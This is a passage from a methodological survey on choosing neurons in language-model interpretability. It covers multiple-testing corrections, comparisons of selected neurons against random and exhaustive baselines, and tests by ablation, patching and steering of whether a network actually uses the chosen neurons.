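*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper deliberately repeats this mistake with a randomly initialised BERT. It tests many directions in many layers for a correlation with the sentiment of 300 film reviews, and some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05.

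The same thing can happen when a researcher tests several set sizes. Suppose the running example's set of eight neurons is one of seven sizes tested, ranging from 4 to 256 neurons. If the heuristic is no better than chance and the seven tests are independent, at least one will have a p-value below 0.05 about 30% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/7 = 0.0071. The running example's 0.012 misses it. Reaching this threshold at all requires at least 139 draws, since 1/140 is 0.0071. The next table shows how the number of draws affects a chosen set that is better than 99.8% of all random sets:

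| Random sets drawn | Number that may match the chosen set | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 139 | 0 | 76% |
| 250 | 0 | 61% |
| 279 | 1 | 89% |
| 1,399 | 9 | over 99% |

Drawing 250 random sets is worse than drawing 139, because in both cases the chosen set fails the test if even one random set matches it, and 250 draws give more chances for a match. It is best to draw *N* sets so that *N* + 1 is a multiple of 140, preferably a large one.

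Holm's method is never stricter than Bonferroni. With seven tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Vankadaru and colleagues used it for 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a paired test that uses only the examples where two interventions lead to different results. They found no significant difference in any of the 16, but warn that some of the datasets had fewer than 50 positive test examples, too few for a reliable negative result.

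Both corrections ignore the fact that tests at different budgets are related. A set of 16 that includes the chosen eight will probably do well if the eight do. The maximum-statistic method takes this into account:

1. For each random baseline, replace every neuron in the heuristic's ranking, in order, with a different random one from the same layer. The first 4, 8, 16 neurons and so on then give a random set for every budget.
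2. At each budget *k*, convert every score to $z = (v - \mu_k)/\sigma_k$, where the mean and standard deviation are over all the random sets and the chosen one.
3. For the chosen ranking and each random one, keep only the largest *z* over the seven budgets.
4. Compute (*b* + 1)/(*N* + 1), where *b* is the number of random rankings whose largest *z* is at least as high as that of the chosen ranking.

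The conversion in step 2 is necessary because random scores usually vary more at small budgets, and those budgets would otherwise dominate the maximum. In the running example, the chosen ranking's largest *z* is about 2.5, at eight neurons. If seven of the 250 random rankings reach 2.5 at some budget, the p-value is 8/251, or 0.032. This is below 0.05 and already accounts for all seven budgets. The Bonferroni-corrected p-value is seven times 0.012, or 0.084. The researcher must choose between the two methods before seeing the results.

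Testing seven budgets in 32 layers for 100 concepts would mean 22,400 tests, and a Bonferroni correction would require almost 448,000 random draws for each test. It is much easier to choose the layer and budget on validation data and run one test per concept on the test data.

For a list of concepts, researchers often control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *i* for which

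$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m} \times 0.05.$$

It then accepts the first *i* results. Lin and colleagues applied it to 72 combinations of model and concept and accepted 42. At a rate of 5%, we would expect about two of the 42 to be false. That is reasonable for a survey of many concepts, but a paper that highlights one of the 42 needs stronger evidence for that one.

A threshold that isn't adjusted for the number of candidates is much weaker. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* starts with 256 candidates per layer and, after an intermediate screening, keeps those more than two standard deviations above the random mean. If all 256 reached this final test and none mattered, about six would pass by chance.

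### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state their uncertainty, the baselines they tested against and the scope of the claim. For a comparison with random sets, this takes only a few lines. The effect size is the most important item to include, because a p-value depends on how much random sets vary as well as on the chosen set's lead over them. If random sets had a standard deviation of 0.002, a lead of 0.005 would have the same *z* as the lead of 0.05 here.

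| What to report | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Number of draws | 250 random sets, two of which score at least as high as the chosen set |
| Matching rule | Eight neurons per set, with the same number from each layer as in the chosen set |
| Full distribution | A plot or file of all 250 scores, with their mean (0.70), standard deviation (0.02) and middle 95% (0.66 to 0.74) |
| Effect size | An AUROC 0.05 above the random mean, or 2.5 standard deviations of the random scores |
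| Interval type | A 95% paired bootstrap interval for the difference, 0.031 to 0.069, over test examples with the neurons fixed |
| Number of tests | Seven budgets, with a maximum-statistic p-value of 0.032 |

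## What comparisons with random sets and with exhaustive search have found

Few studies have compared a search for neurons against random sets, and fewer have compared one against an exhaustive search. They use different models, scores and definitions of a neuron, so we can't pool their numbers. But their results broadly agree on where selecting neurons helps.

### Sets of one to eight neurons

Gurnee and colleagues made a large comparison at small budgets in 2023. For over 100 concepts, in every layer of seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they selected one to eight neurons by several methods and also at random. They trained a logistic probe on each set, took the layer with the highest F1 on held-out data, and averaged the results over concepts and models:

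| Method | *k* = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.729 | 0.755 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.880 | 0.886 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.890 |
| L1 regression | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.897 | 0.906 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.896 | 0.902 |

A single neuron chosen by mean difference does better than eight random ones. The lead of mean-difference selection over random selection falls by almost half, from 0.259 with one neuron to 0.135 with eight. Choosing neurons by F-statistic always gives results within 0.001 of choosing them by mean difference.

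The random scores are surprisingly high. A probe that always predicts "present" would average an F1 of about 0.33, weighting each dataset by its number of concepts. Using one random neuron closes more than a third of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, and using eight closes nearly two-thirds. But two features of the design inflate the random sets' scores.

The random neurons came from a pool of the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest mean differences. This pool is a sixteenth of the layer in the largest model but half of it in the smallest, so the random scores average over baselines of very different difficulty. Suppose that 50 of a layer's 16,384 neurons are informative and that all 50 are in the pool. A random set of eight would include at least one of them 2% of the time if drawn from the whole layer, but 33% of the time if drawn from the pool. The real pools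 probably contain many useful neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues scored single neurons on two-word phrases, one to five usually stood out, but the rest of the top 50 still had high F1 scores.

Taking the best layer also helps random sets more than chosen ones. If chance gives random sets a standard deviation of 0.05 within a layer, and the layers are otherwise equally good, the best random set in a 32-layer model scores about 0.10 above the average. The published figure is based on that best set. A ranking returns the same neurons every time, so it gains from the choice of layer mainly when some layers really are better. The lead at one neuron would probably have been larger than 0.259 if the random sets had been unfiltered and the layer had been chosen on validation data.

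The paper's text also overstates how close the methods are. It states that the top methods are always within 1% of each other, but for the five methods other than random choice, this is true only at two neurons. They span 1.4 points at one neuron and 2.0 points at eight, where scores range from 0.886 for mutual information to 0.906 for L1. At eight neurons, optimal sparse probing is within 0.4 points of L1, but the mean-difference method is 1.6 points behind L1, which is still a small loss for a method that runs about 27 times as fast.

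The table has no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell which of these gaps would persist with other concepts. If, for illustration, the difference between two methods had a standard deviation of 0.05 across concepts, the 95% interval for the average difference over 100 independent concepts would be about ±0.01. Optimal sparse probing's lead of 0.012 over the mean difference at eight neurons would slightly exceed that margin, but L1's lead of 0.004 over optimal sparse probing would not. Many of the concepts are related, such as the parts of speech, so the true intervals may be wider. The lead over random neurons is much larger and would exceed any plausible margin.

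The averages may also hide concepts that no small set of neurons encodes. False statements needed about 1,024 neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues report that prefixes and suffixes also did not appear to be sparsely represented, although a probe on many neurons detected them fairly accurately. They suggest that the token's embedding already contains this information, so there is little reason for training to produce neurons dedicated to it.

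### Separating the neurons from the probe

Every score in the table depends on both the neurons and the probe. Gurnee and colleagues used the same kind of probe for every method, so the differences between rows come from the neurons. Antverg and Belinkov showed in 2021 that earlier studies often lacked this control. Researchers usually ranked neurons with a probe and then tested the ranking with the same probe, which made it hard to separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe.

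Here are invented accuracies for two probes, P and Q, each tested with three rankings:

| Source of the ranking | Accuracy of probe P | Accuracy of probe Q |
|---|---|---|
| Probe P | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Probe Q | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Random order | 0.70 | 0.81 |

P's ranking is better than Q's by 0.04 with either probe. A researcher who tests each ranking only with its own probe gets 0.80 for P and 0.84 for Q, and wrongly concludes that Q finds better neurons. Q scores higher only because it is a better classifier. Even with random neurons it reaches 0.81, which is more than P reaches with its own ranking.

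Antverg and Belinkov found that this happens in practice. They studied grammatical properties such as number and tense in multilingual BERT. They ranked neurons by the coefficients of a linear probe, by the greedy search with the Gaussian probe, and by mean differences. They then tested these rankings with both probes, using random and reversed rankings as controls. In about half of the cases, the controls tested with one probe beat the other probe's own ranking at some set sizes. So if a new method comes with its own probe, a high score is weak evidence that the method finds good neurons.

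The study also tested whether the highly ranked neurons affect what the model does. One experiment set these neurons to zero. Another shifted them towards their average for a different value of the property, for example from singular to plural, and checked whether the model then produced the same word in its other form. The best neurons for probing were not the ones that most influenced the output. Ranking by mean difference, which uses no probe, did best in this test. The study used coordinates of BERT's hidden state instead of MLP neurons, so its figures may not carry over to the neurons discussed here, but the risk of mistaking a good probe for good neurons applies to both.

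Even with a single shared probe, a score measures only how well a set of neurons predicts the label. It can't confirm that the ranking found the "right" neurons, since nobody has a list of those. Fan and colleagues (2023) tried to get around this by comparing the methods with each other. They assumed that a neuron is more likely to be important if several different methods select it, and rated each method by how well it agreed with the others. The methods shared over 60% of their top-ranked neurons, and the ranking by mean difference was the most consistent with the rest.

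The assumption is questionable because methods can agree by making the same mistake. In the earlier example with neurons A, B and C, the rankings all choose A and its near-copy B, so a vote among the methods would penalise forward selection for finding the better pair, A and C. Agreement also seems to depend heavily on the methods and data. Two sets of equal size that share 60% of their members have a Jaccard similarity of 0.43, while Blicharz and Grunwald found a similarity of at most 0.19 between the units selected by L1 and by individual AUROC.

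### Sets of thousands of neurons

In *NeuroActiSep* (September 2026), selected neurons did worse than random ones. The task was to predict, from the last token of a factual question, whether the model's answer would be false. The researchers ranked all the MLP neurons in three models with seven to eight billion parameters. Each neuron's score was the difference between its means for false and true answers, weighted by how strongly the neuron writes to the residual stream. (The number they used for each neuron was its activation minus the value that goes into the nonlinearity, which is not quite the activation as defined here.)

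They kept as many top-ranked neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, which is 3,584 or 4,096 and less than 1% of the neurons in the model. For comparison, they drew 50 random sets of the same size from all layers and trained linear probes on everything. These are the AUROCs on 8,000 questions from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts, with three-fold cross-validation:

| Units given to the probe | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
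|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons, average of 50 sets | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Residual stream, last layer | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |
| High variation but low score | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The average random set, in the second row, does better than the selected neurons. The other rows alone would make the selection look successful, because the selected neurons beat the residual stream in every model, the lowest-ranked neurons are close to chance, and the control for variation is far behind.

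The random scores have standard deviations of 0.002, 0.005 and 0.003, so the selected sets are roughly two, three and five standard deviations below the random mean and score lower than most random sets. Mistral's gap of 0.004 could easily be due to chance, since the selected set's score varied by 0.006 between folds. The gaps of 0.015 for Qwen and Llama are harder to attribute to chance, though the Qwen result is still uncertain because there are only three folds and no paired intervals.

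How could neurons chosen for their connection with false answers do worse than random ones? The likeliest reason is that they duplicate one another. Suppose that every neuron in a set has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, a mean difference of δ between the classes, and noise that has a correlation of ρ with the noise of every other neuron in the set. The best linear probe then simply adds up the activations. The average of *k* neurons still has a mean difference of δ, but its variance is (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*, so the separation between the classes is

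$$D^2 = \frac{k\,\delta^2}{1 + (k-1)\rho}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

As *k* grows, *D*² approaches δ²/ρ and no further. A large set of strong neurons can therefore be worse than a large set of weak ones, if the strong ones share more of their noise. In this invented example, the selected neurons have δ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.3, and the random ones have δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.005:

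| Neurons in the set | AUROC, selected | AUROC, random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 256 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 4,096 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The first 16 selected neurons provide nearly all the information available from the selected neurons, because even an unlimited number of them would carry only as much information as about three independent neurons (1/ρ). For the random neurons, this limit is 200.

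The paper suggests that many highly ranked late neurons carry overlapping information, and some of its other results fit this explanation. Most of the selected neurons are in the later layers, but scores stop rising once neurons from the middle layers are available. At the model's midpoint, selecting the top 1% of each layer did about as well as selecting twice as many neurons from all the layers up to that point. The paper did not measure the correlations between these late neurons, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

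Overfitting could also contribute. Each probe had up to 4,096 coefficients and only about 5,300 training examples. As noted earlier, the inputs were not on a common scale, which weakens the penalty on the selected neurons. This may help them at small budgets, but with thousands of coefficients it may make their probes overfit more than those trained on random neurons. Standardising the inputs and tuning the penalty for each set should close the gap if overfitting is the cause. If the cause is redundancy, the gap should remain until the researcher replaces some of the correlated neurons.

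### The same ranking at smaller budgets

The researchers then tested budgets of 4 to 256 neurons on two other question datasets, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They kept the ranking from CounterFact but trained new probes on each dataset. This time they compared the selected neurons with 250 layer-matched random sets per budget.

On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average in all three models at all seven budgets, with the largest margins at the smallest budgets. On TruthfulQA, they beat it at five budgets for Mistral (up to 64 neurons), six for Llama (up to 128, and only slightly), and none for Qwen, or 11 of the 21 combinations of model and budget. TruthfulQA has far fewer questions than TriviaQA, so small differences on it mean little. The neurons may also transfer less well to TruthfulQA because it tests common misconceptions instead of simple facts.

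These counts compare the selected neurons only with the average random set, so they are weaker evidence than Monte Carlo p-values would be.

On TriviaQA, 16 selected neurons were enough to outperform a linear probe on the last layer's whole residual stream. The best results came with 512 neurons for Mistral and 256 for the other two models, far fewer than the thousands tested on CounterFact. When the researchers compared selected neurons with random ones on CounterFact, they may therefore have selected many neurons that ranked too low to be useful.

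The two experiments differ in more than the budget, so they don't establish that selected neurons beat random sets below a few hundred neurons and lose to them above that. The random sets that won on CounterFact came from all layers, while the ones that lost on TriviaQA came mostly from the late layers, where the selected neurons are concentrated. If late neurons are redundant, random sets matched by layer share the selected neurons' disadvantage. For five of the six combinations of model and dataset, the best scores came from rankings restricted to the first half or three-quarters of the layers, so it's plausible that random sets from all layers would have done better on TriviaQA too. Settling this would require running both kinds of random set at every budget on the same data.

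The paper's main results also lack a comparison with an equal number of random neurons. With a small neural network as the probe, the thousands of transferred neurons did better than every other method in four of the six combinations and came second in the other two. The other methods include probes on the residual stream and on the output of the last MLP block. Given the results on CounterFact, random neurons might have done as well as the transferred ones.

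### Comparisons with exhaustive search

Comparisons with random sets and with an exhaustive search show where a heuristic falls between the bottom and the top of the range. For language model neurons, the closest thing to an exhaustive search in these studies is the optimal sparse probing of Gurnee and colleagues. It scores highest at two to five neurons, but beats the mean difference by at most 0.012. From six neurons onwards, it scores slightly below L1.

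The optimal method can do worse than the L1 heuristic here because it was limited to 50 neurons and often ran out of time, while L1 was applied to 1,024. The comparison therefore can't show how close L1 comes to the best set in a layer, but it suggests that adding 974 candidates helps at least as much as searching the first 50 more thoroughly.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (June 2026) makes an exhaustive comparison on small artificial problems. The data are points in a plane, and each concept is a cluster of 10,000 points. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the points and looked for the units that best identify each cluster. The largest autoencoder in this comparison had 32 units, which form about 15 million sets of up to eight, few enough to try them all. With 64 units there are 4.4 billion sets of exactly eight, too many to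 search feasibly, according to the paper.

The simplest heuristic, which takes the units with the highest individual F1 scores, nearly matched the best F1 of the exhaustive search but needed more units to do so. The paper calls the difference in F1 subtle and the heuristic near-optimal, which is fair if the aim is a good score. However, the heuristic overestimates the minimum number of units a concept needs.

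This study predicts that a concept is present only if all the selected units are active. Suppose, for example, that a concept is present in 100 inputs and that units A, B and C are active on all of them. A is also active on 40 other inputs, B on the same 40 and five more, and C on 60 inputs that activate neither A nor B.

| Units | Inputs on which all are active | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 0.83 |
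| B | 145 | 0.82 |
| C | 160 | 0.77 |
| A and B | 140 | 0.83 |
| A and C | 100 | 1.00 |
| A, B and C | 100 | 1.00 |

The ranking adds B before C, so it needs three units to reach a perfect F1, while exhaustive search finds two units that reach the same score. Comparing F1 alone would not show this difference in size.

Adding units can raise the F1, but it can also do serious harm because the rule requires all units to be active. For one concept that no single unit can separate from the others, the F1 rose from 0.41 with one unit to 0.85 with four in one type of autoencoder, and from 0.46 with one to 0.96 with three in another. With too many units, the F1 often fell to zero because no input activated all of them. A linear probe doesn't have this problem, since it can ignore a useless neuron. For this reason, and because the units come from autoencoders and the data are synthetic, the results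 may not carry over to sparse probing. The researchers also used the best of ten training runs for each type of autoencoder, although they report that averaging over the runs gives similar results.

The study also tested image embeddings and sentences from reviews, where the autoencoders were too large for an exhaustive search. In one type of autoencoder, the ranking by F1 needed far fewer units than the other heuristics to reach a similar score. In the other type, L1 regression needed the fewest units, but the F1 ranking generally reached the highest score. These results favor the F1 ranking more than the exhaustive comparison does, but they only compare it with other heuristics, and all of them may have used more units than necessary. L1 regression selects units for a weighted sum, so it was also at a disadvantage if the study scored its units by the same all-active rule.

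Evidence also comes from the reverse problem of finding the concepts that best describe a given neuron. La Rosa and Gilpin found that when concepts overlapped, beam search missed the best combination for 10 to 40% of explanations, even though it is more thorough than forward selection. In their dining room example, the description beam search found still reached 88% of the best possible score, so a search can often miss the optimum and still score close to it.

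When two concepts never occur in the same place, "A or B" covers the areas of both and "A and B" covers nothing, so the value of a combination is fairly easy to predict from its parts. Overlap allows good combinations whose parts look poor separately, much like two neurons that are useful only because one cancels the other's noise. Neurons in a layer overlap a great deal, so heuristics for selecting them could well miss the best set about as often. This is only an analogy, and nobody seems to have measured the rate for sets of neurons in a language model.

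Their optimum is also restricted to descriptions built by adding one concept at a time to everything before it, so the search can include "(A or B) and C" but not "(A and B) or (C and D)".

### How the advantage depends on the number of neurons

In every one of these studies that compares selected sets with random sets at several sizes, the advantage of selection is largest for the smallest sets. According to *NeuroActiSep*, Vankadaru and colleagues found the same in medical language models, where random sets of a few hundred neurons recovered much of the signal.

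Some of this decline is inevitable. When *k* equals the size of the pool, only one set is possible, so the selected and random neurons are the same and the lead is zero. Random sets also start further below the maximum score, so they have more room to improve. In the table from Gurnee and colleagues, each doubling of *k* raises the random score by about 0.06. The score for neurons chosen by mean difference rises by 0.025 from one neuron to two, and by only 0.016 from four to eight.

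To get around the ceiling, we can count how many random neurons it takes to match a selected set. If the random scores kept rising by 0.065 per doubling, as they do between four and eight neurons, it would take about 18 random neurons to match the best single neuron and about 34 to match the best eight. These rough extrapolations are probably too low, because the gains must slow down eventually. But they suggest that matching a selected set takes about 18 times as many random neurons when the set has one neuron and only about four times as many when it has eight, so the ceiling alone doesn't explain the decline.

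The number of random neurons needed to match a selected set shows how widely a network spreads a concept. If 20 random neurons do as well as five selected ones, the information is spread across the layer. If it takes 5,000, a few neurons hold most of it. A researcher who compares selected and random sets at only one size can't tell these cases apart, and may find a large lead or none depending on the size chosen. It is better to compare them at increasing sizes until they perform equally well.

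Comparison with random sets is much less useful for choosing between heuristics. In the same table, every heuristic beats random neurons by at least 0.13 in F1, while the heuristics are never more than 0.02 apart. The exhaustive results suggest that even methods this close in F1 can differ meaningfully in how many neurons they need. Researchers making a claim about the smallest set should therefore compare heuristics by the number of neurons needed to reach a fixed score.

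## Testing whether the network uses the chosen neurons

The scores compared so far come from probes, which can succeed even if the network doesn't use the chosen neurons. To find out whether it does, the researcher has to change the neurons' activations while the network runs and measure the effect on its output.

### How a readable neuron can be idle

A neuron affects later layers only through its output weights. If $u_i$ is the list of numbers that neuron *i* adds to the residual stream per unit of activation, the output of the MLP block (apart from a constant) is

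$$\sum_i a_i\, u_i.$$

Suppose neurons A and B are both 1 on French text and 0 on everything else. A's output weights make French words more likely as the next token. B's output weights point in a direction that no later layer uses. A probe on either neuron has an F1 of 1, but setting A to zero makes the model worse at French, while setting B to zero changes nothing.

B could also be in a later layer and only copy information that A computed and wrote to the residual stream. Setting A to zero would then silence B too, while setting B to zero would leave A's effect intact. Training probably leaves few neurons completely unused, but the network may well use B for something other than what the researcher expects, such as choosing French quotation marks.

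*Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore treats reading a variable and steering with it as two separate tests.

### Ways of changing an activation

Researchers use four main interventions. The first two are forms of ablation, which removes whatever a neuron's activation reveals about the input.

| Intervention | New activation of neuron *i* on input *x* |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the neuron's average over a reference set of texts |
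| Patching | $a_i(x')$, its activation on another input *x′* |
| Scaling | $\alpha\, a_i(x)$ for a chosen strength α |

Each method of changing the neurons' activations can put the network in a state that no real text produces, and the output may then change for that reason alone.

**Zero ablation** replaces a neuron's activation with zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. If a neuron always stays between 8 and 12, later layers have never received a zero from it, and the unfamiliar input may do more damage than the lost information. Zero is much safer for a neuron that is inactive on most tokens. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) warns that zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb later ones that matter. With zero ablation, its reduced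 models had to keep more components to perform well.

**Mean ablation** sets each neuron to its average over a set of reference texts. The average is usually a less extreme value, but a combination of averages can still be impossible. Suppose one neuron is 1 on French and 0 on English, and another does the reverse. With equal amounts of both languages, mean ablation sets both to 0.5, which no passage does. If the reference texts are nearly all English, the French neuron's average is close to 0, so later layers receive roughly its English value for every passage. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead tests the constant that keeps the model's loss as low as possible. If the model still gets worse, a badly chosen constant can't be the explanation.

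**Patching** replaces the chosen neurons' values with values the network produced on another input. If the new values all come from one input, they are consistent with each other, but they may still conflict with the neurons left unchanged. The other input may also differ in topic or length, so it is best to use pairs that differ only in the concept. Arora and colleagues use pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent" to study whether the model chooses "are" or "is". Patching in values from another input with the same concept is a useful control, since it should change little.

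**Scaling** multiplies a neuron's activation by a chosen strength. A strength of 0 is zero ablation, 1 leaves the activation unchanged, and larger values amplify it. High strengths take the activation outside its normal range. Because each block normalises the residual stream before using it, a very large contribution from a few neurons also reduces the relative size of everything else in the stream.

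If zeroing a set has a large effect but mean ablation and patching have almost none, the unnatural zeros probably caused the effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reran its main experiments with mean ablation to check whether the results depended on the ablation method.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Let *P* be all the neurons in the pool, and let *B*(*T*) be a score for the behaviour when the neurons in *T* work normally and the researcher ablates the rest of the pool. Two tests of a set *S* are then

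$$\text{necessity} = \frac{B(P) - B(P \setminus S)}{B(P) - B(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{B(S) - B(\varnothing)}{B(P) - B(\varnothing)}.$$

Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the researcher ablates only *S*. Sufficiency is the share that remains when *S* is the only part of the pool left intact. For example, suppose the score is 5 for the intact network, 1 with the whole pool ablated, 2 with only *S* ablated and 4 with only the rest of the pool ablated. Necessity is then (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, and sufficiency is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75.

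Arora and colleagues apply the same two measures to subject-verb agreement, using mean ablation. They call sufficiency "faithfulness", and their "completeness" is one minus necessity. Their score is how strongly the model favors the correct verb form. With their best selection method, about 200 MLP neurons scored almost perfectly on both measures. They count one neuron at two token positions as two, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. They also chose the neurons by their estimated effect on the output, so these neurons were more likely to pass than neurons chosen by a probe.

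A set can be in use and still have a necessity of zero. Suppose neurons A and B are both 1 on French text, and zero is the ablated value. The results for A alone depend on how later layers combine the two:

| What later layers compute | Necessity of A | Sufficiency of A |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, A + B): either is enough | 0 | 1 |
| (A + B)/2: each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| max(0, A + B − 1): both are needed | 1 | 0 |
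| B: A is idle | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, ablating either A or B alone changes nothing because the other takes over, but ablating both removes the behaviour completely. Testing only the necessity of each neuron would give the same result for A and B as for the idle neuron in the last row, whereas testing sufficiency distinguishes them.

If a set has low necessity, it also makes sense to ablate it together with the neurons that correlate most strongly with it. A large joint effect would suggest redundancy. ("Checking whether the set is stable and the only one" covers the search for such alternatives.)

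Ablating everything except a handful of neurons is a harsh test, because it removes grammar and topic along with the concept. A gentler version runs the network on an English passage $x^-$ and patches in only the chosen neurons' activations from a matching French passage $x^+$:

$$\frac{B(x^-\text{ with } S \text{ from } x^+) - B(x^-)}{B(x^+) - B(x^-)}$$

Here *B* could be the probability that the next word is French. The result is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if the model behaves as it would on the French passage.

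The results of both tests depend heavily on which behaviour the researcher measures. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studies a model that reasons in text before giving an answer. When the model's full state was replaced with one from elsewhere, the next answer it mentioned was the intended one in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. But the edit had almost no effect on the final answer, which changed in 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% with no intervention.

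### Random sets for interventions

Changing any neurons may affect the output, so interventions need a random baseline just as probe scores do. The random sets must be matched more strictly than for probes, however, because the size of the edit matters. Changing neuron *i*'s activation by $\Delta a_i$ moves the residual stream by a distance of $|\Delta a_i|\,\lVert u_i \rVert$, where $u_i$ is the neuron's vector of output weights. A chosen neuron whose activation changes by 3 and whose output weights have a norm of 2 moves it by 6. A random neuron with values of 0.5 and 1 moves it by 0.5, so the chosen neuron could easily have a larger effect even if it has nothing to do with the concept.

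Vankadaru and colleagues compute a quantity that would be suitable for matching, although they use it to compare neurons' contributions:

$$c_i = \frac{|a_i|\,\lVert u_i \rVert}{\lVert \text{output of the MLP block} \rVert}$$

A matched comparison could then work as follows:

1. For each chosen neuron, find the neurons in the same layer with a similar typical activation and a similar output-weight norm.
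2. Draw one of them at random for each chosen neuron, without repeats, to make a random set with the same number of neurons in every layer.
3. Apply the same intervention to this set, at the same strength and on the same inputs, and record the effect.
4. Repeat this at least 99 times, and preferably several hundred. Compute the Monte Carlo p-value and a paired bootstrap interval for the chosen set's effect minus the random average, as for probe scores.

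Neurons that are similar one by one can still make edits of different total size, because their contributions may add up or cancel, so it helps to compare the total distance moved as well. Another option is to rescale the random edits to match. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) pushes a model's state along the direction a probe reads and compares this with pushes of the same length in random directions. Rescaling single neurons is riskier, because a neuron that is usually weakly active may need an activation it never normally has.

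The test has to compare the chosen set with the random sets directly. In the steering experiments of Vankadaru and colleagues, steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 (95% interval 0.007 to 0.019). That interval excludes zero, so the result would have counted as a success if compared only with no intervention. But steering random neurons also changed the output, by 0.008 (interval 0.005 to 0.010), and the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero.

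*Prune to Probe* (2026), which temporarily zeroes MLP neurons to test whether a model can stop reasoning, adds a stricter condition. It rejects any case in which random interventions have a large effect, even if zeroing the chosen neurons has a much larger one. It argues that the model's state in such a case is sensitive to disturbance in general, so the effect of the chosen neurons can't be attributed to a specific mechanism. This rule will discard some real effects, but that seems acceptable when the aim is to make a claim about particular neurons.

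The researcher should also check what else the intervention damages. A common measure is the language-modelling loss on general text, which is the average surprise at each token given the ones before it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If ablating a set of neurons raises the loss by 8% on French and 7% on everything else, the network uses those neurons, but not particularly for French.

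Gurnee and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2023 for single neurons that respond to a language or a type of document. In their smallest model, zeroing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and barely changed the loss on other text. In their largest model, which had about 43 times as many neurons, zeroing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, an effect 40 times smaller. With only two models, the close match between these ratios could be a coincidence, but it suggests that ablating one neuron in a large model will show very little even if the model uses that neuron. The test would then need many examples or a larger set of neurons.

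### Hallucination neurons in medical models

Vankadaru and colleagues (July 2026) tested both reading and control. They used four models with seven or eight billion parameters and about 21,000 medical questions per model, and trained probes to predict whether the model's answer would be false. These are the AUROCs at each model's best layer:

| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Dataset's error rate alone |
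|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.72 |
| Meditron | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.67 |

Selected neurons clearly outscored random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and by about 300 neurons random sets scored just as well. Scores were highest at roughly 300 to 750 neurons and then fell, probably because the larger probes overfitted. L1 regression did not find a small set either, keeping between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons depending on the model.

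The last column was calculated for this report from the paper's counts. The questions come from four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron answered 74% of one dataset's questions wrongly and 5% of another's. Scoring each question by its dataset's error rate alone gives an AUROC of 0.77 for Meditron and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA, almost as high as the probes. Within the largest dataset, the probes for these two models reach only 0.58 and 0.59, so they may mostly detect which dataset a question comes from. Almost any few hundred neurons would carry that information, and there is no reason to expect that changing it would improve the model's answers. The probes for BioMistral and Llama outperform the error-rate scores by much more, so they must also use other information.

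The researchers edited activations in a single layer and tested the effect on the held-out 20% of questions. They intervened separately on individual neurons, on the main direction along which the activations vary, and on the direction from the average activation for correct answers to the average for false ones. The controls were random neurons, unrelated directions and an intervention of strength zero.

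None of the targets gave reliable control. Raising the strength of the edits didn't help, since the log-odds of a correct answer changed by −0.0045 per unit of strength, with an interval of −0.033 to 0.020. *Lagged Coupling* also varied the strength in the cases where it found no effect, and the response was flat over the whole range. A flat response makes it less likely that the edits were too weak.

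The result is good evidence that these edits aren't a practical way to correct the answers, but weaker evidence that the model makes no special use of the selected neurons. The interval for the difference between selected and random neurons extends to 0.0096, so the selected neurons could have about twice the effect of random ones. The paper also doesn't state how many random sets it used for steering or how it matched them.

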